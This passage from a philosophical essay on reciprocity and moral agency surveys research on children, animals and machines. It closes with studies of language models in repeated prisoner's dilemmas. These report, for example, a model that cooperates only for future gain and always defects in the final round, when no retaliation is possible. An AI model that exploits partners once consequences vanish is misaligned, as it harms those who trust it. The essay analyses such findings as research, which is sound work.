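| 6 | Acting on principles that one would accept from any position | Everyone affected must be able to accept the decision |

Kohlberg thus put exchange at stage 2 and the Golden Rule at stage 3. Some children could recite the Golden Rule but understood it as a rule of exchange. When he asked what they should do under the rule if someone hit them, they said they should hit back. Stage 6 uses a more demanding form of the Golden Rule, which Kohlberg called "moral musical chairs". Each person imagines being everyone else involved and gives up any claim he could not defend from their positions. The chemist cannot defend his price once he imagines being the dying woman, but she can still defend her claim to the drug when she imagines being him.

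Premise 1 seems to require something like stage 3. A boy at stage 2 can plan exchanges, like Minsky's deliberating mind, without thinking that other people have the same claims as he does. Kohlberg also came close to premise 2 when he held that each moral stage requires a certain level of logical thinking and of skill in seeing other points of view, though neither guarantees that a person will reach it.

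*A Longitudinal Study of Moral Judgment* (1983), by Anne Colby, Kohlberg and others, gives some support to Kohlberg's sequence. It reports that 58 of the boys, followed for about twenty years, generally moved through the stages in order. But few reached stage 5, and there were too few examples of stage 6 to keep it in the scoring manual. If moral agency required the highest stages, most adults would not be moral agents, so a defender of the argument has to require only a much lower stage.

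The interviews also measured how well boys could explain themselves. A child may see that his brother has a fair complaint years before he can say why, and a glib child may repeat a principle he never applies to himself. Experiments in which children give, take and refuse things can reveal abilities that interviews miss.

### Paying back kindness and harm

*Paying Back People Who Harmed Us but Not People Who Helped Us*, which covers five experiments with 330 children aged 4 to 8, reports that the children did not favour someone who had helped them, although they remembered who it was. Chernyak (2019) explains in *Grudges come naturally to kids* that she and her colleagues had expected young children to return favours readily. They tested this with a computer game in which a child met four characters whom she believed to be other children. All four received a sticker and she got none, but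 then one of them gave her theirs. Later she got a second sticker and had to give it to one of the four.

In another version, one of the characters stole the child's sticker. When the child could take a sticker from someone, she usually took it from the thief. Children of the same ages therefore repaid harm but not help.

The experimenters also asked children whom they *should* give the sticker to. Seven- and eight-year-olds named the child who had helped them, while younger ones picked at random. Finally, the experimenters told some children a story about two characters who thought they ought to return each other's favours. These children were much more likely to repay the giver than children who had heard about kind acts that nobody returned.

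The effect of the story is a problem for setting the threshold at seven. One short story can't have raised a child's general level of cognition, so the younger children seem to have been able to follow a rule they hadn't yet learned. Premise 2 can still be true, since a child needs some level of cognition to learn from the story, but that level must be lower than we would infer from the age at which children repay spontaneously. The children may also have learned only what to do with stickers. Nobody asked them whether a giver who got nothing back would have a fair complaint.

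Other experiments have found that children repay help at a much younger age. *The specificity of reciprocity* (Vaish, Hepach and Tomasello, 2018) tested 80 three-year-olds, who played with two puppets at games that used up marbles or wooden cubes. When some of the children ran out, the first puppet gave them four of its own. With others, it said it had finished playing and tipped four out of its container, and they fell near the child. The remaining children watched the first puppet do one of these things for the second. When the children could later share with the first puppet, those it had helped on purpose were the most generous.

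The gain alone doesn't explain why these children shared, since the marbles that fell near them were just as useful. The puppet's kindness alone doesn't explain it either, since they gave less if they had only seen it help someone else. Their response looks like an early form of gratitude, which Strawson thought was a response to goodwill, but it may not include any thought about what the child owes. Vaish and colleagues also report an earlier study in which three-year-olds, but not two-year-olds, shared more with a puppet that had shared with them.

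The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The three-year-olds could share with only one puppet, which was sitting beside them, while the children in the computer game had to pick one of four characters on a screen. A young child might feel friendlier after someone helps her, and so share more with that person, without thinking that the helper has a better claim to her sticker than anyone else. The type of partner may also matter. *Young children display an increase in prosocial donating* (Messer, Burgess and colleagues, 2017) studied pairs of real children who were just over six on average. A child could choose a larger or smaller reward for her partner without giving up anything herself, and was more generous after a previously selfish partner had become more generous to her.

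Returning harm also seems to require less insight into other minds than returning kindness. *The Development of Theory of Mind and Positive and Negative Reciprocity* compares preschool children who passed and failed a false-belief test. To pass, a child must realise that someone who did not see a toy being moved will look for it in the old place. The children accepted or rejected an offer to share some resources, and later decided alone how to divide resources with a partner. Only those who had passed the test followed a fair offer with a fair division of their own, but children in both groups tended to reject unfair offers and then be selfish themselves.

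### When a complaint works both ways

A child who refuses a bad deal objects to getting less than someone else, but she may not think that others could object when she gets more. In *The Ontogeny of Fairness in Seven Societies* (2015), Peter Blake and colleagues tested how children respond to both kinds of inequality, using 866 pairs aged 4 to 15. One child in each pair could accept a division of sweets or reject it, leaving both with none. In all seven societies, children rejected divisions that gave them one sweet and their partner four. Older children also tended to reject four for themselves and one for their partner, but only in Canada, Uganda and the United States.

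This gap between the two kinds of refusal is close to the difference between having a complaint and understanding reciprocity. But fifteen-year-olds in the other four countries could surely see the other child's point of view. They may have thought it silly to throw sweets away, or learned different customs about what lucky people should do. The experiment measures what children will give up for equality, which depends on their culture as well as their understanding.

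Children can also know what is fair before they do it. In *I Should but I Won't* (2013), Craig Smith, Blake and Paul Harris gave children aged 3 to 8 some stickers to divide. Even the youngest said they should share equally, but they kept most of the stickers. Only the seven- and eight-year-olds shared almost equally. Looking only at how the children divided the stickers would have underestimated what the younger ones understood about fairness.

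Even children who feel bound to repay favours may do so wrongly. *Children Cheat to Return a Favor* (2025) finds that children as young as five will sometimes break a rule against cheating to help someone who has helped them. They have learned that they owe their helper something, but they give too little weight to what they owe everyone else.

### Whether infants judge other people

If children had some moral understanding almost from birth, it would be hard to set any threshold in childhood. *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom, seemed to provide evidence of such understanding. Infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill while one character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the infants could reach for either character, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. Because the infants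 had never met the characters, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom wrote, in a passage that Scientific American quotes, that these evaluations had "one crucial component of genuine moral judgements".

Damian Scarf and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012). The climber bounced at the top of the hill after the helper pushed it there, and infants may just like whichever character they associate with bouncing. When Scarf's team made the climber bounce at the bottom, infants preferred the character that had pushed it down. Hamlin replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (2015) that the climber in Scarf's films did not keep its eyes on the top of the hill, so infants could not tell what it wanted. In her own experiments, infants preferred the helper when the climber looked towards its goal, whether or not it bounced.

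In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) then tried to repeat the original result with Hamlin's advice. Sixteen of their 32 infants chose the helper, the number expected by chance.

*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2024) was a much larger attempt, and its results were equally discouraging. Its 37 laboratories tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months, of whom 567 met the criteria for analysis. Among those who saw a climber with eyes, 49.34% chose the helper. Among those who saw the same pushes applied to an object without eyes, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%. Hamlin was a co-author, so the study was not just a contest between her supporters and her critics.

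The result counts heavily against the hill experiment, but it doesn't settle whether infants prefer helpers in other situations. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) cites a pooled analysis that still finds this preference with the failed replications included. In the paper's own online experiments with 141 infants, one puppet returned a lost ball and another took it away. The infants looked more at the puppet that always helped. But they showed no reliable preference when each puppet acted out of character just one time in five, so this ability is still far from judging what people deserve.

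Even on the most favourable reading, these studies do not show that infants understand reciprocity. A baby can prefer helpers without realising that anyone could ask her for help. The studies matter more to those who, like Darwin, think that morality begins with inherited dispositions, because a preference for helpers would be a useful disposition to start with.

### Cucumber, grapes and disappointment

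The best-known evidence for a sense of fairness in animals comes from capuchin monkeys. In 2003 Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal taught pairs of them to trade a token for food. When both monkeys got cucumber, they usually cooperated. When one got a grape for the same task, the other often refused to give up her token or rejected the cucumber, and some threw it. Brosnan and de Waal thought the monkeys objected to getting less than their partners.

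A monkey might instead be disappointed because she can see a grape and isn't getting it. To test this, the experimenters included a condition in which they put the grape in an empty cage. They reported an additional effect when a partner received the grape. *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals*, a 2019 review, lists four later studies that replicated the capuchin result and others that found something similar in chimpanzees, macaques and dogs.

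*No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) reached a different conclusion after reanalysing the original data from 23 studies, with 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. The odds that an animal would refuse its food were about 1.3 times as high when a partner was doing better, but chance could explain this difference. Seeing better food multiplied the odds of refusal by about 1.7, which was harder to put down to chance. Once an animal had seen the better food, whether a partner got it made no further difference. Disappointment would explain this result, which is hard to explain if the animals were comparing themselves with others.

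The result for capuchins alone is less clear. The five capuchin studies in the analysis included only 43 monkeys. Two found that the monkeys objected to unequal treatment, one found this only in some conditions, and two did not find it. The pooled estimate was too uncertain to rule out either no effect or a fairly large one, and the evidence for disappointment was inconclusive in capuchins too. Ritov and colleagues also had to leave out seven studies whose data they could not get, and they excluded the research on dogs because it measured refusals differently. Their analysis shows that a famous video is poor evidence that capuchins care about fairness, but it does not show that capuchins don't care.

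Even if every replication had succeeded, the monkeys' refusals would not make the outcome fairer. *Inequity aversion in dogs* compares these experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes a division of money and a second can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Rejecting a low offer therefore prevents the proposer from profiting. A monkey that throws away her cucumber may be expressing anger, but she ends up with even less while her partner still has the grape.

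A monkey that understood reciprocity would also recognize the unfairness when she was the one who got the grape. *Mechanisms Underlying Responses to Inequitable Outcomes in Chimpanzees* (Brosnan and colleagues, 2010) reports something like this in chimpanzees, which were more likely to refuse a grape when their partner got only a carrot. This is much more interesting than refusing a cucumber when a partner gets a grape, though a chimpanzee might also refuse because it is nervous about eating a grape in front of a jealous neighbour.

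### Tomasello on joint activity

In *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), the psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that fairness came from doing things together, not from exchange, where other researchers have looked for its origin. He suggests that at some point early humans could no longer get enough food alone. Two people might hunt an antelope together, with one chasing it towards the other, who waited with a spear. Each needed the other, and each could refuse to hunt again with a lazy or greedy partner.

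To hunt in this way, both partners had to understand what each role required. The chaser couldn't stop to pick berries and the spearman couldn't fall asleep, no matter who had which job that day. Tomasello thinks this taught people to see themselves and their partners as equivalent, because the same standards applied to anyone in a given role. They could then regard a partner as equally deserving of the meat, and accept a partner's protest as one they would make themselves. Later, as groups grew, people extended these expectations to everyone who shared their customs.

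This account gives premise 1 a plausible history that doesn't depend on counting favours. A person can owe her partner half the meat even if he has never given her anything, because they caught it together. On this account, as on Piaget's, people learn to respect one another by cooperating as equals.

Tomasello's main evidence comes from children and chimpanzees, since nobody can observe the early hunters. Katharina Hamann, Tomasello and others tested pairs of three-year-olds in *Collaboration Encourages Equal Sharing in Children but Not in Chimpanzees* (2011). Two children pulled ropes together to bring some toys within reach, but three toys ended up near one child and one near the other. The child with three was more likely to share the toys equally when the two had pulled together than when they had worked separately or found the toys already there. Working together made no such difference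 for chimpanzees.

Not everyone accepts such a sharp contrast between children and chimpanzees. Christophe Boesch, who studied wild chimpanzees in the Taï forest in Ivory Coast, reported that they took different roles when hunting monkeys and that hunters got more meat than those who hadn't hunted. Tomasello suspects that each chimpanzee goes wherever it has the best chance of a catch, given where the others are, and that hunters get more meat because they are close to the kill and beg hard. The experiments with ropes and toys show that working together makes small children share more equally, as Tomasello's theory predicts, but they don't establish what happened in prehistory, because other histories could have led to the same result.

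### Korsgaard's break and Rowlands's moral subjects

Philosophers can agree about what children and animals do and still disagree about where moral agency begins. Korsgaard thinks there is a sharp break between humans and other animals. In *Morality and the Distinctiveness of Human Action* (2006), she distinguishes intelligence from reason. An intelligent animal learns about the world and finds new ways to get what it wants. A rational animal can also examine its motives and judge them. A lioness may be skilled at stalking zebras, but on Korsgaard's view the lioness doesn't ask whether her hunger is a good enough reason to kill one.

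This ability could be all or nothing even if intelligence is not. Either the lioness is aware of her hunger as a possible reason to act or she is just hungry. A child has crossed Korsgaard's line when she wonders whether wanting her brother's spade makes it right to take it, even if she answers poorly. Korsgaard doesn't think this makes humans more important than other animals. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), she argues that we have duties to animals although they can have none to us.

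Mark Rowlands places many animals between her two groups. In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), he argues that some of them are moral subjects, which act for moral reasons but aren't responsible for doing so. For example, an elephant that struggles to lift a dying companion may be moved by the companion's distress. Rowlands thinks this concern for another's suffering is a moral reason even if the elephant can't reflect on it.

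He also attacks the idea that reflection gives people control over their motives. If a desire can make someone act, another desire can presumably make her reflect on the first and decide as she does. The question of control has then only moved from her first motive to her thoughts about it. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks reflection is free of causes. It is less damaging to premise 1, which requires only that she can see that others have claims on her, and she can see this whatever caused her to reflect.

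According to Ring's *The Moral Agency of Animals*, Rowlands thinks these animals don't understand enough to be responsible, and so denies that they are moral agents. Ring thinks Rowlands's middle category is unstable, because an animal that acts *for* a moral reason must be able to keep track of that reason. Otherwise it is only responding to it, as an elephant would be if it lifted any large object that groaned. Ring also thinks Rowlands confuses moral agency with moral autonomy, an ideal that only some humans can aim at, and so fails to recognize that some animals are responsible.

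### Apologies between dogs

Dorna Behdadi, whose article with Munthe recommends judging machines by their place in human practices, takes a similar approach to animals in *A Practice-Focused Case for Animal Moral Agency*. Behdadi defines a moral agent as anything that takes part in a practice of holding others responsible and answering for itself. Members of such a practice have expectations of one another, react when someone breaks a rule, and accept excuses or apologies. Behdadi argues that dogs and wolves do all this when they play.

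A dog usually invites another to play by bowing, with its front legs on the ground and its rear in the air. If the other dog is looking away, the first dog barks or nudges it before bowing. Strong dogs bite less hard than they could, and high-ranking dogs may roll onto their backs, which would be foolish unless they expected their partners not to take advantage. When a dog bites too hard, its partner may stop and cock its head. The biter often bows again, and the game resumes. Other dogs avoid or chase off those that cheat repeatedly, but they are lenient with puppies, much as people make exceptions for small children.

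A sceptic can say that dogs follow these rules to avoid being bitten. Behdadi replies that large dogs also hold back with small ones who could never hurt them, so they have probably come to care about the rules themselves. Another objection is that dogs can't give reasons. The reply is that people, too, often explain themselves without words. A man who bumps into someone in a queue can raise his open hands and look surprised, and the other person will understand that it was an accident.

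The man's gesture works because both people could put its meaning into words if they had to. The meaning of a dog's play bow is less clear. In *Investigating the Function of Play Bows in Adult Pet Dogs* (2016), Sarah-Elizabeth Byosiere, Julia Espinosa and Barbara Smuts examined videos of pet dogs. The dogs mostly bowed after a pause, apparently to restart the game, and the bows were not especially associated with bites or other actions that a partner might misread. If a bow is only an invitation to keep playing, it is a weak example of an apology.

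Dogs' play still looks more like mutual accountability than a flycatcher's refusal to help an unhelpful neighbour does, because each dog can object and each adjusts to the other's objections. To show that a dog understands this, an experimenter would need evidence that it connects objecting with being objected to. One possible test is whether a dog that has just been bitten too hard becomes gentler with a third dog that hasn't yet objected. If it does, it may have learned from its own complaint what others could complain about. If it becomes gentler only after the third dog yelps, it is following a useful rule to ease off when another dog yelps.

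### A line or a slope

*Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?* (Simoneau-Gilbert, 2025) rejects a cognitive threshold for moral agency and distinguishes two capacities that bear on it, knowledge and self-control. These need not increase together. A teenager may know why he shouldn't hit his brother but be unable to stop himself when he is angry, while an obedient five-year-old stops at once with little idea why. They can't be ranked on a single scale, so it is hard to say what level of cognition both must reach.

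The studies of children mostly support the view that understanding of reciprocity comes in degrees. Three-year-olds notice whether someone meant to help them and know that they ought to share equally, yet most children don't spontaneously name a helper as the person to repay until they are seven. Children also seem to come to understand reciprocity one subject at a time. A girl may realise that "I had it first" is as good an argument for her brother as for her, but need several more years to see that he can also expect her to keep his secrets.

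The best evidence for a threshold comes from the false-belief test. If only children who understand that others can be mistaken return a fair offer, they may need that insight before they can see an exchange from the other side. But the study compared children who already differed, and those who passed the test may also have been older or better with words. Kohlberg's sequence offers some support too, because a person who has not yet grasped exchange is unlikely to grasp the Golden Rule. However, it shows only that some steps come before others, and each step could still be gradual.

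Korsgaard could accept all this, since a child might become able to step back from her wishes at a single moment and then spend ten years learning to do it well. Rawls's image of the circle is also compatible with this. But no experiment has identified that moment, and the belief that there is one comes from Korsgaard's account of reasons rather than from the study of children.

People can also draw a sharp line for practical purposes where nature has none. In England and Wales a child becomes criminally responsible on her tenth birthday, though nobody thinks she gains a new capacity that day. Courts need a fixed age because they have to treat similar children alike. Parents can be more flexible, and may expect a six-year-old to answer for kicking her friend but not for repeating something she heard about the neighbours' divorce. If moral agency comes in degrees, premise 2 should say that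 a being is responsible only for wrongs it can understand. This would still excuse a being that cannot understand any wrongs, but it would not divide all minds into two groups.

Age is also a poor guide to what moral agency requires, because children change in so many ways at once. Between three and seven, a child's memory and vocabulary grow, she learns to wait, she starts school, and she spends far more time with children who won't give way to her. Any of these changes might help her understand reciprocity, and some might be irrelevant, but in typical children they all occur together. Even in humans, some abilities are sometimes present without others. Blair found that autistic children who failed false-belief tests still distinguished moral wrongs from conventional ones. Dogs may be sensitive to a playmate's objections without being able to explain them. Darwin's two conditions, social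 instincts and intellect, may also occur separately.

The usual tests of moral reasoning rely on the person tested having had a human childhood. When a teenager explains why Heinz's wife has a stronger claim than the chemist, an interviewer can assume that he has also owned toys, lost them, grabbed other people's and faced complaints about it. He may not live up to his answer, but he has that experience. A machine that learned to give the same answer from text would lack it, so its answer would be much weaker evidence that it could recognise a complaint against itself.

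## Which machines fall below the line

Premise 3 holds that some machines have not reached the level of cognition that reciprocity requires. This is plainly true of thermostats. A thermostat cannot recognise a complaint, so if it overheats a baby's bedroom, the parents adjust or replace it. The premise is much harder to judge for a system that can discuss the baby, the heating and whose fault it was.

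### Two ways of sorting machines

Moor sorts machines into four kinds by the part ethics plays in what they do. He calls all four "ethical agents", although they include watches, which are not moral agents in the sense used here.

| Moor's kind | What qualifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions have good or bad effects, intended or not | A digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time |
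| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built ethical considerations into it, usually for safety | A cash machine that checks the balance before it pays out |
| Explicit ethical agent | It picks out what matters ethically in varied situations and resolves conflicts between principles | A future relief robot that decides whom to help first after a disaster |
| Full ethical agent | It makes such judgments and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will | A normal adult human |

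Moor recommends that engineers aim for explicit ethical agents and leave open whether a machine could ever be a full ethical agent. If an explicit ethical agent went wrong, he says, people could hold it causally responsible and then repair or reprogram it. Strawson would call this the objective attitude, since nobody would ask the machine to answer for anything.

The line in premise 1 matches none of Moor's boundaries. Suppose a relief robot divides tents fairly between families and explains its decision, then takes the last generator to charge itself. If it can't see that the families are entitled to object, just as it would object to a family taking two tents, it is an explicit ethical agent that doesn't understand reciprocity. A robot that did see this would satisfy premise 1, even without free will.

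Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, in *Moral Machines* (2009), rate machines on two scales, how much they do without direct human control and how sensitive they are to morally relevant facts. A machine has operational morality if its designers and users have made all the moral decisions for it, as with a gun that has a childproof safety catch. It has functional morality if it can assess and respond to some moral considerations. Full moral agency lies at the top of both scales. An autopilot rates high on the first scale and very low on the second, because it flies for hours by itself but responds to little besides the safety and comfort of the flight. A program that advises doctors on ethical problems may rate low on the first and high on the second.

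It is useful to rate language models separately on autonomy and moral sensitivity. If a company gives a model a credit card and permission to place orders, the model immediately becomes more autonomous, but no more sensitive to what it owes the suppliers.

Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, argues that most current AI applications are only implicit ethical agents, because their moral behaviour comes from built-in safety limits rather than deliberation about values. This description fits his examples, self-driving cars and content filters, but it fits language models less well, since they can discuss dilemmas for which nobody wrote a rule.

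In 2009, Moor thought the most credible way to judge a robot's ethical competence would be to ask it to justify its decisions, because people often disagree about which decisions are right. A robot that gave persuasive reasons would have been remarkable then. Persuasive reasons are weaker evidence when they come from a language model, which may only have learned from text what justifications sound like. This is one reason to look at what models do when they can gain by treating someone badly.

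### How language models play repeated games

*Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Akata, Schulz and colleagues, reports an influential set of experiments. The journal version appeared in 2025, but the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are historical. The researchers described a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in words and asked each model for its next move. One partner was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. OpenAI's GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected for the rest of the game.

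GPT-4's constant defection doesn't show that it misunderstood the game, because standard theory recommends defecting throughout a game of known length. When the researchers told it that other players sometimes make mistakes, it started to cooperate again, as people tend to do when they hear the same thing. That looks like accepting an excuse, although GPT-4 may just have treated the remark as a hint about what the researchers wanted.

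A second game gave clearer evidence that GPT-4 could work out what its partner was doing but used this only when told to predict the partner's move first. Two players win points only if they choose the same event, but one prefers football and the other ballet. GPT-4's partner alternated between the two, which is how people often settle such conflicts, but GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite. When the researchers asked it to predict its partner's moves, it got the pattern right from round 5, and from round 3 if it was watching two other players. When they made it predict before each choice, it began to take turns.

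Models played better in two other studies, but still had weaknesses. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), models competed against 240 well-known strategies and matched or outperformed the best of them, such as tit-for-tat. They detected changes in an opponent's strategy within a few rounds, but adapted less well than people to changes in the environment. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) tested six models using the same procedures as for human volunteers. The models used many of the same rules of thumb as people, but applied them more rigidly. Those trained to reason step by step did well when they could calculate the best move, but had more trouble working out what their opponents were doing.

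*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the largest comparison, covering 25 models from seven companies on 38 games. Most games in the cooperation category, which includes several versions of the prisoner's dilemma, lasted ten rounds, and the models were told this. The table shows three very different models, with tit-for-tat for comparison.

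| Player | Cooperates after partner cooperates | Cooperates after partner defects | Cooperates in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | 2.1% | 1.0% | Under 2.7% |
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 0% | If partner cooperated in round 9 |

People usually cooperate only 10 to 20% of the time in the last round, when the other player can no longer retaliate. Affonso suggests that Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake, since it mentions fairness in its written reasoning even at the end. But tit-for-tat, which values nothing, also cooperates in the last round with any partner that has just cooperated. Affonso accepts that Opus 4.6 may simply not have reasoned backwards from the end of the game.

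Gemini 3 Pro seems to have cooperated only for the sake of future gains. It cooperated more than half the time up to round 9 but never in round 10, when it could defect without consequences. Hobbes's Foole would have played the same way. The model's play is evidence of foresight, which tit-for-tat lacks, but not that it had any reason to cooperate besides future gains.

Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Opus 4.6, but these rates are not fully comparable because the models had different partners. Nine of the most capable models played only against fixed strategies, usually once each, while the other sixteen also played against one another. A model that reciprocates will cooperate more often if its partners are cooperative. The first two columns of the table depend less on the choice of partners and still show very large differences between models.

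The models' general abilities don't explain these differences, since all 25 were fairly similar at coordinating with others and at thinking several steps ahead. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in the newer GPT-5 Nano. In Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over four generations. Which company trained a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or reasoning ability. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, and cooperation could easily shift again in the next generation.

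More capable models tend to agree more closely with human moral intuitions, but Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. They say that a capable model without such training does not show the same agreement. None of this refutes premise 2, because GPT-5 Nano may understand reciprocity and not act on it, like a clever swindler. But it means that nobody can infer a machine's level of cognition from how well it treats its partners.

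### The same game with a different story

A player that understands what it owes its partner should not change its choices because of irrelevant details. Akata and colleagues renamed the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, and invented new cover stories. Under most of these changes, GPT-4 still rarely returned to cooperation with a partner that had defected once.

Other models have been less consistent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5's choices depended little on the structure of a game and heavily on whether the story was about diplomacy or a casual friend. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) reconstructs results for three models and four games from earlier published rates. It finds that a story about friends sharing something raises cooperation by about 31 percentage points compared with a story about business.

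People's willingness to cooperate also depends on how a situation is described. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross reported in *The Name of the Game* (2004) that volunteers cooperated about twice as often when the experimenters called a prisoner's dilemma the "Community Game" as when they called it the "Wall Street Game". This doesn't show that the volunteers failed to understand reciprocity. Friendship may also be a relevant detail, since people can reasonably expect more from a friend than from a rival firm.

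Sensitivity to the size of the payoffs is another doubtful case. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) multiplied every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by the same number. Larger payoffs made Mistral Large more likely to defect and GPT-4o less likely, though both are older models. Larger payoffs also tempt people more, so a change in behaviour could reflect a weak will rather than a failure to understand.

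A fairer test would change something that has no bearing on what anyone owes. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), a model plays ten rounds against each of four fixed strategies, and the researchers vary such things as whether it reads the history of the game as a table or as a story. They measure its sensitivity to a change by

*S* = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + |Δ₃| + |Δ₄|)/4

where each Δ is the change in its cooperation rate against one of the four opponents. Suppose that reading a story makes a model cooperate 20 points more with tit-for-tat and 20 points less with a random player, and makes no difference to the other two. Its average change is zero, but *S* is 10 points, because the formula ignores the direction of each change. A high score for a change of this kind would count against understanding, since a partner who has been cheated has the same complaint in either format.

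### What a learned pattern would get wrong

A model may also have read about the game. The prisoner's dilemma appears in thousands of textbooks, so a model could reproduce tit-for-tat's moves from memory. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes a way to detect this using four versions of each game. The first is the familiar version. The second has a new story and new names for the options, and the third also has different numbers. The fourth changes the payoffs so that what people usually do is no longer advantageous. The researchers also ask each model separately whether it recognises the game.

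In their ultimatum game, for example, a player who rejects an offer normally gets nothing, but in the fourth version gets 40 points. If the offer is 37 points, a model that calculates its own gain will accept it in the normal game and reject it in the fourth version, but a model that has only learned that people accept fairly even offers will accept it in both.

Unfamiliar games are a good way to tell calculation from memory, but passing requires no concern for the other player, because selfish calculation would produce every right answer. A test of reciprocity also has to check whether the model meets the standards it invokes when it complains, as with the robot carer's trolley.

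Researchers could test for reciprocity by reversing roles. Suppose two language-model agents share a fixed amount of computing time. In half the trials the agent being tested uses more than its share, and in the other half the other agent does. Let *p* be how often the tested agent demands compensation when it is the victim, and *q* how often it offers compensation when it is at fault. If *p* is 90% and *q* is 40%, the tested agent takes its own complaints much more seriously than other agents' complaints.

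An agent that always complained and always gave in would also have a gap of zero. Some of the accusations should therefore be false, like Ana's complaint about the alarm she slept through, and some of the overruns should have a good excuse, such as an instruction from the person in charge. An agent that understood reciprocity would accept from others any excuse that it would offer itself. The quarrel should also be unusual, such as two programs arguing over whose notes are filling up a shared memory, because the agent would have fewer precedents to copy than in a quarrel between neighbours over a hedge.

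Another test is whether an agent will help a partner that helped it earlier but has since lost all power to reward, punish or report anyone. The last round of a repeated game comes close to this test, and Gemini 3 Pro failed it. But an agent that helps might just be generous to everyone. If it can help only one of two powerless partners and regularly chooses the one that helped it, that is better evidence that it recognises a debt. Even then, it might be following the rule "help those who helped you", as the flycatchers seem to.

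The hardest test is whether the agent cooperates when doing so interferes with its own goals. Points in a game usually mean money to a person, but to a language model they may only be numbers in the instructions, so a model that gives up two points has not obviously made a sacrifice. An agent with a job to finish has more to lose. Suppose it has promised to hand over a computer at noon and will miss its own deadline if it does. If it keeps the promise anyway, the promise has some influence on its decision.

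A rule such as "always keep promises" could still produce that behavior. The experimenters could check by having the other agent say at eleven that it no longer needs the computer. An agent that followed the rule blindly would still stop at noon and leave the machine idle. One that understood why it owed the computer to the other agent would keep working, because the other agent had given up the only claim on it.

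A model might pass all of these tests using a pattern learned from text. That might be enough for Ryle, but someone who agrees with Block would also want the model to process complaints against itself and complaints against others in the same way internally, rather than use a separate mechanism that apologizes whenever anyone is annoyed.

### Whether people return favours to machines

Mutual accountability takes two parties, so it also matters how people treat machines that cooperate with them. Until recently, the evidence suggested that people treat such machines rather badly. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023), in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, call this the "machine penalty". In one experiment they review, a player could take a risk by trusting a second player, who then decided whether to repay that trust. Among people in the second role, 75% repaid a human but only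 34% repaid a machine, although they had expected both to be equally cooperative.

The penalty doesn't depend on how the machine behaves. In another experiment, pairs of people played 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each believing the other was a machine. They cooperated less than people who knew they were playing a human, and the gap stayed about the same throughout.

People may have had a sensible reason for keeping the money. A survey of 160 experiments found that 82% of the instructions did not specify what would happen to a machine's earnings. A participant who assumed that the machine had no use for money could take it without thinking that anyone lost out. That assumption concerns whether machines have a stake, as on the bargain view, not whether they understand what people owe them.

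Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, studied 234 people in repeated prisoner's dilemmas that lasted five rounds on average. Most played against GPT-5.2, and some against each other. Without chat, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds. This rose to 84% with a single chat before the game and 85% with a chat before every round. People who could chat before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person, though this difference was no longer reliable in the later games. No human pairs played without chat, so the study cannot show whether people cooperate less with a machine than with a person when they can't talk first.

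The strategies differed more than the totals. With a human partner, tit-for-tat was the most common strategy and described 40% of people. With the AI, nobody appeared to use it, and 40% cooperated whatever happened. GPT-5.2's play looked most like tit-for-tat. It almost always began by cooperating and rarely defected first, but after a defection it punished for longer than people did.

Anwar and Georgalos warn that so few games went wrong that they can't clearly distinguish people who would always cooperate from people who never had a reason to stop. If the difference is real, it has at least two possible explanations. People may trust a predictable machine and see no need to discipline it. Or they may see no point in punishing it, in which case they cooperate with it without holding it to account.

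People do blame machines. According to Bonnefon and colleagues, people blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for a similar crash, but when a car and its driver both fail to react, they blame the driver more. Behdadi and Munthe, who want to start from practices such as blaming, would find this one unsettled. It doesn't clearly show what people think a car could answer for.

### Four machines compared

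Four systems show how much the verdict on a machine depends on the view used to judge it. The first two are the familiar thermostat and tit-for-tat program. The third is an insect-like robot such as Genghis, a six-legged machine that Rodney Brooks built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1980s. It climbed over obstacles and followed warm bodies. The fourth is a current language-model agent that orders supplies for a shop, remembers its dealings and writes to suppliers.

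| Judged by | Thermostat | Tit-for-tat program | Insect-like robot | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
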